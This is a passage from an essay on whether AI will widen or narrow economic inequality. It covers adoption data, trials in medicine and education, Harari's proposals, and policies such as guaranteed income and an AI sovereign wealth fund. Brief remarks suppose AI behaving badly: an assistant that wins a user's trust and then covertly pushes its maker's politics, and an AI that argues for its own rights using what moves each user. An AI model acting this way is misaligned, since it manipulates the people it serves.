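Losing a job could also do more harm in a poor country. Harari points out that rich countries will have the money to retrain people, while poor countries will struggle to find it. Social insurance covers relatively few workers in developing countries. If an American company's software replaces a worker in Manila, most of the taxes on the company's profits will probably go to governments elsewhere.

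### Gaining less

Poor countries could fall further behind without losing many jobs, because AI does less for them. A chatbot can speed up fewer of a farmer's or bricklayer's tasks than an accountant's. The World Bank estimates that AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing countries, not far below the 18.7% in rich ones. But if exposure and adoption stay at their current levels, it expects AI to raise productivity much less in developing countries.

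*The Global Impact of AI*, a 2025 International Monetary Fund working paper, reached a similar result. It models the world economy using each country's mix of industries, readiness to use AI, and access to data and technology. In this model, AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Better readiness and access reduced the difference but probably could not remove it.

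If AI adds 10% to average income in a rich country and 5% in a poor one, incomes of $50,000 and $2,000 rise to $55,000 and $2,100. The rich country's average income goes from 25 times the poor country's to about 26 times. The gap is wider, but people in both countries are better off, so this doesn't resemble colonial exploitation. The larger worry is about the years afterwards, because a poor country can catch up only by growing faster than rich ones, and a technology that speeds up rich countries' growth more makes this harder.

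The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) warned of such a reversal in a December 2025 report, *The Next Great Divergence*. LSE's *New report from UNDP* (2025) explains that the title refers to the Great Divergence, when the Industrial Revolution left many regions far behind. UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) says that "unmanaged" AI "could" increase inequality between countries. Philip Schellekens, UNDP's regional chief economist, made a stronger claim. Khaleej Times' *AI could increase divide between rich and poor countries, UN report warns* (2025) quotes him as saying that AI "is heralding a new era of rising inequality between countries" after 50 years of convergence. The weaker claim fits the evidence better, because these forecasts depend on how quickly poor countries adopt AI, which is changing every few months.

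In *Nexus*, Harari cites a forecast by the accounting firm PwC that China and North America will receive 70% of AI's economic benefits by 2030. The forecast supports his fear that a few countries will dominate, but China was one of the world's poorest countries in 1980. It caught up during the computer revolution, which other countries had started.

### Who uses AI so far?

UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* reports that AI reached 1.2 billion users in three years, nearly 70% of them in developing countries. But those countries have an even larger share of the world's population. In some rich countries, two in three people use AI, compared with still close to 5% in many low-income countries.

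Microsoft publishes the most regular comparison. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. The second-quarter figures come from *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง* (2026), a report by the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์. "Global North" here means wealthy industrialised countries and "Global South" means the rest.

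| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap as widening, which is true in percentage points. But the ratio has hardly changed, because use has grown by about a quarter in both groups since early 2025. If both continued to grow at that rate, the gap in points would keep widening for years, then shrink as the North had fewer people left to start using AI.

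Countries vary widely around these averages. Although most of the leading models come from the United States, it ranked only 21st in the first quarter, with 31.3%, while the United Arab Emirates ranked first with 70.1%. Thailand had one of the fastest increases, yet only 13.4% of its working-age people used AI by the second quarter.

Microsoft bases its estimates on data from its own products, then adjusts the estimates for the devices people use, internet access and population. The adjustments matter most in countries where people go online mainly by phone, and these countries tend to be poor. Microsoft also counts a student who tried a chatbot once and a programmer who runs agents all day as one user each.

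In data on a single AI product, its Claude models, Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher GDP per person typically has 0.7% higher use per working-age person. At that rate, a country ten times as rich as another would use Claude about five times as much per working-age person. In a later report on conversations from November 2025, Anthropic found no evidence that low-use countries were catching up or that high-use ones were pulling away, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide*.

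Income may matter less than this suggests. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalysed Anthropic's data and found that GDP per person did not explain differences in adoption among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. If that is right, those differences must have other causes, some of which governments may be able to change. Anthropic's data also covers only Claude, which is not especially cheap, so the users it captures may be richer than AI users in general.

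A country's total use of AI can hide low use per person. India accounts for 5.8% of all Claude use, second only to the United States, according to an Anthropic study of the country. But India has more than a sixth of the world's people, so its use per person is about a third of the world average. Over half of India's use is for coding, compared with about a third worldwide, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index*. Programmers in an industry that already sells to foreign clients have taken up AI quickly, but most other Indians haven't.

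### Expertise by phone

The best argument that AI could narrow the gap is that it supplies what poor countries lack most. Training enough doctors, agronomists and engineers takes generations, and many leave for better-paid jobs abroad. The World Bank argues that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. A rich country that gains an AI doctor already has plenty of human ones, whereas a district with no doctor at all could gain far more. (How well such tools work in clinics and classrooms is a question for trials.)

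Developing countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models. They can adapt open-weight models to local languages and problems, and a small model can run on a phone with no internet connection. One called Nuru was better than agricultural advisers at identifying diseased leaves. In the Indian state of Telangana, an AI weather forecast led some small farmers to spend up to a third more on their farms and others to save as much as $560 each. Kenya's courts use AI to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to mediators, which has helped reduce a large backlog.

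The language barrier, one of the main obstacles to using AI, can fall quickly. On a widely used test of general knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 70% in English and 50% in Japanese in 2023. By August 2024, GPT-4o had narrowed the gap to 9 points, and on a harder test a year later, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. Microsoft links these improvements to rapid growth in Japan's use of AI. But Japan is rich, and its people have written an enormous amount online. Developers have much less text to train on in languages with few books and websites.

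Many people also lack more basic things than a good AI model. The World Bank reports that 32% of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity in 2024 and 68% had no consistent internet access. About 900 million people in the region are still offline. Across the region, 89% of ten-year-olds could not read and understand a simple text. Someone who can't read can use AI through a voice call on an ordinary phone, but a call is a poor way to check a contract or write software.

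Companies also have trouble putting AI to work. The World Bank reports that 43% of American firms but only about 23% of formal Indian ones use AI in some way, and the gap is wider for advanced uses. Thousands of pilot projects are under way in developing countries, but the World Bank says definitive evidence that AI has sped up growth or improved public services on a large scale is hard to find.

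### Colonies without soldiers

In *Nexus*, Harari compares the role data could play to that of cotton under colonial rule. Colonial powers took raw cotton from their colonies, made it into cloth and sold it back to them. Similarly, a foreign company might collect a country's medical records, use them to train an AI doctor and charge the country's hospitals to use it.

At present, many poor countries have the opposite problem, because AI developers have too little of their data. An AI tool in Nigeria ordered far too many laboratory tests because it had learned from medical practice in rich countries. A British model for assessing suspected COVID-19 patients did much worse on data from Vietnam. Another tool, for detecting diabetic eye disease, rejected more than 20% of nurses' photographs because the lighting in their clinics was different. Unlike cotton, medical records can also be exported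 without being lost, because the hospital keeps the originals. But a government that gives records away loses the chance to demand something in return, such as cheap access to the resulting system, and its patients may lose their privacy.

Harari's warning about blackmail is more convincing. "When you have enough data you don't need to send soldiers", he said at Davos. A foreign power with a judge's private messages could blackmail the judge without having the best AI, though AI would make it far quicker to search millions of messages for something embarrassing. The danger depends mainly on who can read the data. Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people but only 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, so much of Africans' online data is probably stored in other countries.

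Dependence on foreign AI systems may become the biggest problem. The World Bank warns that developing countries could come to rely on technology they don't control, and recommends that national systems work with several suppliers. A ministry is harder to threaten if it can switch from an American model to a Chinese one. Open-weight models also help, but their share of notable new models has fallen steadily since 2020. Harari wants India to pool resources with other countries because it can't match the two AI superpowers alone. Spending plans support his argument, since five American companies plan to invest about $775 billion in 2026, more than Argentina's GDP.

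The places that could gain most from AI are also the most vulnerable to a supplier cutting off access. If France lost a diagnostic system, patients would wait longer to see a doctor, but in a district that had relied on the system because it had no doctors, patients would have no one to diagnose them.

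## How strong is the case that AI will bring broadly shared progress?

Most optimists about AI accept that a few companies may become extremely rich, but argue that nearly everyone else will gain too, through better medicine, cheaper services and expert help that only wealthy people can afford today. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made this case in the most detail. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what could go right in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He calls this AI a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs at ten to a hundred times human speed.

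Amodei doesn't expect such AI to change everything overnight, because more intelligence helps little when something else is holding research back. Cells grow at their own pace, some data don't exist yet, and clinical trials depend on laws and volunteers. So he asks how much being smarter would help with each problem.

Amodei thinks AI would help enormously in biology. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and that together these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. A small number of researchers make them, often long after they became possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. Amodei concludes that with many more talented researchers, biology could produce such discoveries at least ten times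 as fast. The argument is plausible, but it benefits from hindsight. CRISPR looks overdue because biologists now know which of the thousands of oddities in bacteria was worth pursuing.

He guesses that about half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. Vaccination campaigns eradicated smallpox, and he thinks AI could plan such campaigns better or invent a malaria vaccine that requires only one dose.

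The history of HIV treatment suggests that this timetable is optimistic. Effective drug combinations reached patients in rich countries in 1996, at more than $10,000 a year. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a generic version for about $350 a year. Yet ten years after the breakthrough, most Africans who needed the drugs still weren't getting them, because money and clinics were scarce. Competition cut the price, but treatment on a large scale also took foreign aid.

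Amodei's "dream scenario" for poor countries is economic growth of 20% a year, half from better economic decisions and half from new technology. He says this would bring Sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in five to ten years. At 20% a year, an income of $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, still slightly below China's. Population growth would add nearly two years. The fastest-growing East Asian economies grew about 10% a year, so even reaching China's income in ten years would be unprecedented.

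Amodei trusts markets and voters in rich countries to make new treatments widely available, but he is much less confident about who will own the wealth and considers inequality a harder problem. He sees "no strong reason to believe AI will preferentially or structurally advance democracy". He also expects AI to become so cheap and capable in the long run that comparative advantage no longer keeps people in work, and says society would then need a new way to organise the economy. Harari could agree with most of this. Amodei has since put more emphasis on the dangers. At Davos in January 2026, he followed his hope of curing cancer with a warning of "immense and grave risks", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript.

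### A staff for everyone

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, put the optimistic case to Harari in a 2023 debate for the French magazine Le Point, published as *Yuval Noah Harari (Sapiens) versus Yann Le Cun (Meta) on artificial intelligence* (Grallet and Pons, 2023). LeCun said that everyone would have "a staff of intelligent machines". He added that as a manager and professor he tried to work only with people smarter than himself, so nobody should feel threatened by assistants smarter than they are.

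Harari replied that it depends on who controls the machines. He warned that an assistant that serves its user well 95% of the time could win that person's trust, then occasionally push a political opinion its maker had chosen. LeCun expected people to build AI openly and together, as they built Wikipedia, and thought that systems owned by a single company would not last. More than three years later, open-weight models are some months behind the best private ones. Open systems have survived, as he expected, but so far they have not replaced private ones.

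Harari and LeCun disagreed less about jobs than one might expect. Harari said he didn't think AI would create "an absolute lack of jobs", which is milder than his forecast of a useless class. He worried about the transition, noting that Germany had only four years of high unemployment before Hitler took power. LeCun thought the change would take 10 to 15 years because people need time to learn to use a new technology. That is reasonable for chatbots, but workers don't need to learn anything before an agent can do a whole task by itself.

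LeCun also said that how societies share the new wealth is "a political question" that depends on whom people elect. His optimism therefore depends on people keeping their political influence when the economy needs them less, which is the assumption Harari doubts most.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, offers a version of abundance that tries to answer Harari's later fear that power will pass to machines. Microsoft's magazine The Humanist Review published his conversation with Harari in November 2026, in an issue on abundance and scarcity. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* sets out the company's aim of building extremely advanced AI that always serves people. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Suleyman called AI that improves itself, sets its own goals and acts independently of humans an "anti-goal".

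Diagnosis is one of Suleyman's favourite examples of AI's benefits. In 2025 Microsoft researchers tested a system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It diagnosed up to 85.5% correctly, while 21 experienced doctors averaged 20%. But the doctors had to work without colleagues, books or the internet, and the journal's cases are very different from everyday clinical work. If such a system became cheap, it would spread expertise that is scarce everywhere. Power would not spread in the same way because, as Harari worried in 2018, AI that reliably obeys people will also obey the company that owns it.

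### Do sellers profit most by serving everyone?

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay published by his firm a16z in 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen argues that greed will lead AI's owners to share it widely. According to Aktagon's summary, also titled *Why AI Will Save the World* (2026), the owners of a technology make the most money by selling it to the largest possible market, which is everyone on Earth. Cars and smartphones, for example, began as luxuries and became ordinary. Andreessen also expects wages to rise even if AI keeps replacing labour, and Fortune (2023) quotes him as calling this "a straight spiral up to a material utopia".

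Whether a company wants to serve everyone depends on what people can pay. Suppose one company sells an AI tutor that costs $5 a month per family to run. A hundred rich families would pay $200 a month, and 900 poorer ones would pay $20. At $200, the company makes 100 × $195 = $19,500. At $20, it serves all thousand families but makes only 1,000 × $15 = $15,000, so it earns more by serving only the rich. It can earn even more by selling a basic version for $20 and a premium one for $200, as long as the rich families don't settle for the basic one. Phone makers do something similar, as do AI companies that offer free and paid plans.

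Competition helps the poorer families more reliably. If a second company offers an equally good tutor, each company can win customers by charging a little less than the other, so the price falls towards $5. Everyone can then afford it, and most of the value goes to the customers. The rich families still save more, up to $195 a month compared with at most $15 for the others.

But competition won't make the tutor affordable for the poorer families if it costs $30 a month to run. a16z's *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook* describes the cost of AI as collapsing, which supports his argument. Customers also need an income, though, and Andreessen's spiral stops if their wages fall faster than prices.

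Another exception arises when AI is worth more to its owner than to any customer. An investment fund with an excellent trading program keeps it secret, because selling it would destroy the fund's advantage. A company whose AI could invent profitable drugs or run businesses might prefer to use it for that rather than sell it.

### How much do innovators keep?

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, also from 2023, Andreessen calls innovation in a market "inherently philanthropic" and supports his view with the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create. Nordhaus studied American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001 and measured "Schumpeterian profits", the profits a firm earns from an innovation beyond the normal return on its capital. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) extended the work to major industries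 and again found that innovators kept only a tiny fraction of the value they created.

His figure of 2.2% combines two estimates. Innovators capture about 7% of the value at first, and competition then erodes their extra profits by about 20% a year. The benefit to society lasts much longer. As a rough formula,

share kept = a × r / (r + d)

where a is the share captured at first, d is the yearly rate of erosion, and r is the rate at which we discount future gains. With a discount rate of 9%, this gives 0.07 × 0.09 / 0.29, or about 2.2%.

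AI could change both estimates. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) lists four features that might make AI's effects different from those of earlier automation: it automates mental work, one system can serve the whole world, it has uses in almost every industry, and governments consider it vital to national security. These features could let a leading company capture more of the value and keep rivals away for longer. If innovators captured 20% of the value at first and lost only 5% of that share each year, their overall share would be about 13%. But if rivals eroded nearly all the advantage within a year or two, as they did with GPT-4, the overall share could be less than 1%.

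Early evidence on consumers favours the optimists. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated generative AI's value to Americans by asking how much money they would want to give it up for a month. The average was $98, or about $97 billion a year across 82 million users, while the main developers were earning about $7 billion from it in the United States. People may exaggerate when answering such questions, and many used AI for free while investors covered the losses, but the gap between value and revenue is too large for either problem to explain easily.

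Nordhaus's result is less of an answer to Harari than Andreessen suggests. It compares innovators with everybody else, including landowners and shareholders in other companies, so capital's share of income could rise a great deal without changing the 2% that innovators keep. Customers benefit through lower prices, but cheaper translations would do little to make up for a translator losing her job to AI. And if AI created $5 trillion of value a year, innovators' 2% would still be about $100 billion annually.

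### Two trials in medicine

Some of the best evidence that AI can help ordinary people comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas, and only the riskiest scans went to two radiologists.

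Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that doctors found between screenings, because the scan had missed them or they had grown since, were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown 44% less work reading scans. The trial didn't establish whether fewer women died, which would take many more years.

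Sweden screens women through its public health system, so patients get the better care and taxpayers get the savings. In a private system, more of the savings might go to hospital owners. A country with no mammography machines would benefit very little from the software.

A study in Kenya tested AI under more difficult conditions. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics that the company Penda Health runs in Nairobi. An assistant built on an OpenAI model read clinicians' notes as they worked and warned them of possible mistakes. In a sample of records that independent doctors reviewed, clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

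The patients' own reports were less clear. In the AI group, 3.8% said they weren't feeling better afterwards, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Many patients at such clinics have infections that would clear up anyway, so an effect on health is hard to detect even in a large study. OpenAI staff also helped write the study. But the patients were in a lower-income country and paid modest fees, which makes this better evidence for shared progress than a record exam score.

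### Three trials in classrooms

Wealthy families have long paid for private tutoring, and AI could in principle give every child a tutor. Three randomised trials published in 2026 had very different results.

*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that pupils' maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations after they used Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks in lessons led by their teachers. That is more than a year of typical progress there, and would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Google was testing its own product, and a year's typical progress is small where schools are poor, but the gain is still large for eight weeks.

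*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khan Academy, a free learning website, with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The gains were small and similar to those without the tutor, mainly because students seldom used it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same courses across 30 instructors at an American university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

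The trials differ in too many ways to show exactly why their results differed. The pupils in Sierra Leone had a teacher who made sure they used the tutor, while the students in Tennessee could ignore it. University students may have let the tutor do work they needed to do themselves. In Sierra Leone, stronger students gained most, so the tutor widened the gap within the class even though it helped the average pupil. It may still have narrowed the gap between those pupils and children in richer countries.

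### Does AI help beginners or experts?

In some jobs, AI has brought beginners closer to experts. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a software company where an AI assistant suggested replies during chats with customers. The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with those who didn't yet.

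Workers with the assistant solved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least skilled and least experienced improved by about 30%, while the best became only slightly faster and their work got slightly worse. Workers with two months' experience who used AI did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't. The software had learned from past conversations which replies worked, so it passed the best workers' methods on to everyone else.

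Among small businesses in Kenya, AI helped those already doing well. Otis and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave a random group of 640 entrepreneurs an AI adviser on WhatsApp. It had no clear effect on average, but the stronger businesses did about 15% better than similar ones without it, and the weaker businesses did about 8% worse. If a stronger business had earned twice as much as a weaker one, those changes would raise the ratio from 2 to 2.5.

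The difference probably comes from the kind of help people needed. A customer's question, such as how to reset a password, usually has a correct answer that helps anybody, and the assistant had thousands of examples. An entrepreneur has to decide what to ask and which suggestions suit the business. Otis and colleagues found that weaker entrepreneurs used the adviser as willingly as stronger ones but asked about harder problems. A general suggestion to advertise more can ruin a shop that has no money to spare. Newer models may give better advice, but they can't take everything about the shop into account.

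Even when AI makes workers' abilities more equal, it may not make their incomes more equal. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond didn't measure pay, and the company could raise wages, cut prices or keep the savings. Beginners gained most from the assistant, yet the later payroll data show that employers have stopped hiring the youngest workers in exposed occupations. Both can be true because a tool that makes each beginner more productive may also let a company manage with fewer of them.

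### From a theorem to a treatment

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), although the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes who deserves the credit. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes the ability to prove unsolved theorems like this one.

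The proof won't directly improve flights or weather forecasts. Real fluids consist of molecules and never reach infinite speed, and engineers have used approximate solutions of the equations for decades. The proof could lead to better methods, but somebody would have to find them and build them into software.

A new drug has to pass many more steps before it reaches patients. AI can suggest a molecule in hours, but human trials take years, and about nine in ten drugs that enter them fail. Then a regulator has to approve the drug, a company has to manufacture it, and somebody has to pay for it. A patent also temporarily blocks the competition that would lower the price. AI could speed up several of these steps, and a higher success rate in trials would help most. Amodei accepts that the remaining delays may have a minimum length that intelligence cannot reduce.

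### Benefits with an institution behind them

The trials show benefits for women screened in Sweden, for the accuracy of clinics in Nairobi and for pupils in Sierra Leone. In each case, an institution chose the tool and fitted it into its work, and the people who benefited were already its patients or pupils. Cures for most diseases, growth of 20% a year and goods cheap enough to make up for lost wages are still forecasts. No trial of a single tool can test these forecasts, because they depend on how the whole economy responds.

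The benefits so far are also weak evidence about ownership. When AI finds a woman's cancer early, that helps her more than shares in the company that made the software would, but the company may still become more powerful.

In *Beyond P(doom)*, Andreessen and Girishankar (2026) present institutions mainly as an obstacle, with regulation and policy holding back technology that is ready to use. That is sometimes true, as with slow approvals for new power plants. In the Nairobi clinics, however, the software alone was not enough. At first, clinicians often left its most serious warnings unresolved. Penda then had respected colleagues coach them and had managers track their responses, and the share of those warnings still unresolved at the end of a visit fell from more than a third to about a fifth.

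## What could keep wealth and power dispersed?

Harari also looks to institutions more than to software, telling The Week that "the solution must be institutional, not technological" because no technology is free of bias. But he makes his proposals in scattered essays and interviews, often in a sentence or two, and leaves most of the practical details to others.

### Harari's proposals

In the Atlantic essay, Harari argued that rules on who owns data could prevent a small elite from taking all the wealth and power. Such rules might let patients decide whether a company can train AI on their medical records, or charge the company for doing so. The European Union has taken a small step in this direction with its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025. It gives the owner of a connected car or tractor a right to the data the vehicle generates, so that an independent mechanic can use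 the data.

Harari admits that data are hard to regulate because they are easy to copy. He also asks whether the data about his DNA belong to him, the government, a company or humanity. Those data also reveal a good deal about his relatives, who may not want to share them. One person's data are worth very little to a company that already has a billion people's, so individual owners would have to negotiate together to get much for them. Governments could nationalise data, but Harari warns that people are not necessarily better off under "overmighty governments". Even good rules on data would probably achieve less than he hoped in 2018, because control of AI now depends more on compute than on data.

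In 2023 Harari called for an AI equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, to make sure AI tools are safe before companies release them. He told The Week that institutions should also test AI for bias against women, castes and religions, much as courts guard against biased human decisions. The testers would have to understand systems that may be cleverer than they are. Harari thinks they will need AI's help, and wonders whether they could trust it.

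Requiring expensive tests could also protect the largest companies from competition, even if the rule was meant to restrain them. If approval costs $50 million, a developer with sales of several billion dollars can easily pay, while a start-up with sales of $20 million can't.

Harari advises teaching a broad mix of intellectual, social, emotional and motor skills, because people who can only write code may find that AI writes all of it. In 2018 he said governments would also need to build re-education systems for adults on the scale of twentieth-century schooling. This would help people move between jobs, though nobody knows which skills will keep their value. It would not help much if most human work no longer paid enough to live on.

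Harari suggests that India pool AI research with the European Union, Brazil, Australia and its South Asian neighbours. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, shows that countries can share a machine that none of them would build alone. But its discoveries have little immediate commercial or military value, so its members have less to quarrel about. The members of a joint AI laboratory would have to decide whose companies and armies could use its models, and the laboratory would still need to buy most of its chips from American suppliers.

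In London in October 2026, Harari said that people should use existing AI systems in medicine and transport but give up the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He called that race "ideological, almost religious", according to The Nerve. Ending it would give courts, schools and parliaments time to adapt. However, it is hard to say what companies should stop doing, because a general model that helps doctors may also help engineers build its successor. Each company also fears that its rivals will carry on. Harari criticised this excuse in an Economist interview, which ИноСМИ published in Russian as *ИИ нас победит* (2026). He called it irresponsible to describe an AI takeover as inevitable, and mocked Elon Musk for claiming to be powerless while running one of the largest AI companies.

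He also wants people to refuse AI systems legal rights before growing attached to them. In remarks reported by 凤凰网's *《人类简史》作者赫拉利：现在就应抵制赋予AI权利* (2026), he said that animals can't take part in debates about their own welfare, but an AI could argue for itself and would know what moves each user.

### Income, ownership and control

Most of these proposals don't determine who receives the money made from AI. Economic policies can, but some give people an income from AI without ownership, and others make them owners with no say in what companies do.

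| Measure | Who gains income | Who gains ownership | Who gains control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payments | Everyone who qualifies | Nobody | The payer, if people depend on it |
| Taxes on capital or compute | Whoever receives the government's spending | Nobody | The government, over the money |
| Public fund of AI shares | Citizens, if companies pay dividends | The state | The state, if the shares carry votes |
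| Personal accounts of shares | Account holders | Account holders | Hardly anyone, if holdings are small |
| Competition law | Customers, through lower prices | Owners of smaller companies | More companies |
| Public compute | Users, indirectly | The state | The state and those it admits |
| Open-weight release | Users, through lower prices | Anyone, over their own copy | Anyone with enough compute |

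### Three years of cash

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of unusually large, unconditional cash payments. The research organisation OpenResearch worked with two non-profits, which gave 1,000 randomly chosen people $1,000 a month for three years and another 2,000 people $50 a month for comparison. Participants were aged 21 to 40, lived in Texas or Illinois and had an average household income of about $29,900, which the larger payments raised by 40%.

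Recipients worked one to two fewer hours a week than the comparison group, and the share who were working or looking for work was 4.1 percentage points lower. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. For every dollar of payment, a household's other income fell by about 28 cents, which left it 72 cents better off. Recipients used most of the extra time for leisure, and they didn't find better jobs. They felt better in the first year, but by the second their well-being was no higher than the comparison group's.

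Most people therefore kept working, which should reassure anyone who expects free money to make people stop. The trial is one of many. Corinth and Mayhew (2026) count 35 randomised trials among American cash pilots, 30 of which report employment results.

The payments do not appear to have increased people's political influence. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports that recipients became no more likely to take part in politics. Richer Americans vote more than poorer ones, but the trial ruled out an effect large enough to explain that difference. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* adds that recipients thought slightly better of their state's governor, who had no role in the payments, possibly because they were in a better mood. A government that did pay them might gain more goodwill, and voters who relied on its money might hesitate to oppose it.

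The trial can't show what would happen in an economy without work. Pathways to Work, a US government database, records that 58% of the participants had jobs, and pay for low-income workers was rising quickly at the time. The payments were too small for most people to live on and ended after three years, so giving up a career would have been risky. Payments to a thousand people in 19 counties can't change rents or wages much, while payments to everyone might. Because charities paid, the trial couldn't test what happens when people depend on a government that can cut them off.

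A universal payment of $1,000 a month to about 270 million American adults would cost around $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of GDP.

### Taxing AI

Amodei suggested in June 2026 that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, governments could pay for long-term income support by taxing AI companies or raising the capital gains tax, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). But people generally pay capital gains tax only when they sell an asset. A founder whose shares have risen by $20 billion owes nothing on that gain until then, and can borrow against the shares instead of selling them. A higher rate gives the founder more reason not to sell.

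A tax on compute would be harder to put off, because a large data centre uses as much electricity as a city, which makes it difficult to hide. But a company would owe the same amount whatever its profit. Suppose a trading fund and a company that makes AI tutors each use $100 million of compute a year. The fund makes a profit of $200 million and the tutoring company makes a loss. A 10% compute tax would cost each $10 million, while a 5% profits tax would raise $10 million from the fund and nothing from the tutoring company.

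Companies can also avoid either tax by moving profits or data centres abroad. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on large multinationals' profits to limit tax competition between countries. In January 2026 they agreed to exempt American multinationals from important parts of it. The exemption matters a good deal for AI, since most of the leading AI companies are American.

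### A public share in AI companies

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill that U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders released in June 2026, would make the public part-owner of the AI industry. Any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI would have to issue new shares to the government until the government owned half the company. A company with 100 shares, for example, would issue another 100, so its existing shareholders would keep their shares but own only half the company.

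The bill covers data centres, AI chips and advanced robotics as well as large models, so it could affect many companies beyond the few at the frontier. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the free-market research group American Action Forum, criticises this wide reach.

The fund could pay out 5% of its value each year, which Sanders estimates would initially provide about $1,000 per person. For around 340 million people, that would require a fund worth

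$340 billion / 0.05 = $6.8 trillion

The fund couldn't sell its shares, so Sanders expects the money to come from dividends, although he acknowledges that many AI companies aren't profitable. Large American companies usually pay annual dividends of only 1% or 2% of their share price. At 1.5%, each person would get about $300 a year. The government could use its votes to demand larger dividends, but the companies would then have less to invest.

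Those votes are the main difference between Sanders's bill and the "public wealth fund" that OpenAI has proposed, which would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. Sanders wants the public to be able to "stand up and say no" to harmful developments. His bill would give the government half of each class of shares, so at Anthropic the government would presumably receive a counterpart to the single share that gives the founders control.

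Under Republicans, the government has also taken stakes in private companies. The Council on Foreign Relations discussion *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* counts about 30 such deals, including one that gave the government 10% of the chipmaker Intel. President Trump has talked about making the public "a partner" in AI companies, but had published no details by July, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

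Public ownership doesn't guarantee a steady income. Alaska pays residents a dividend from its oil fund, and the bill lists payments of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023 and $1,000 in 2025. State politicians decide each year how much to pay out and how much to keep for public services.

Amodei also mentions universal capital accounts, in which people would own assets individually. Owning assets would be more secure than receiving payments, but poor people might have to sell them. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies, and many sold theirs cheaply to buyers who went on to control large businesses. A ban on sales would prevent this, but it would also stop people from using their savings in an emergency.

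All these schemes also help only people in the country that adopts them, so a dividend for Americans does nothing for a textile worker in Bangladesh. In the interview translated by ИноСМИ, Harari points out that Musk wants the government to send cheques to people who lose their jobs to AI, yet wants to save money by cutting aid to Africa.

### Competition, public computers and open weights

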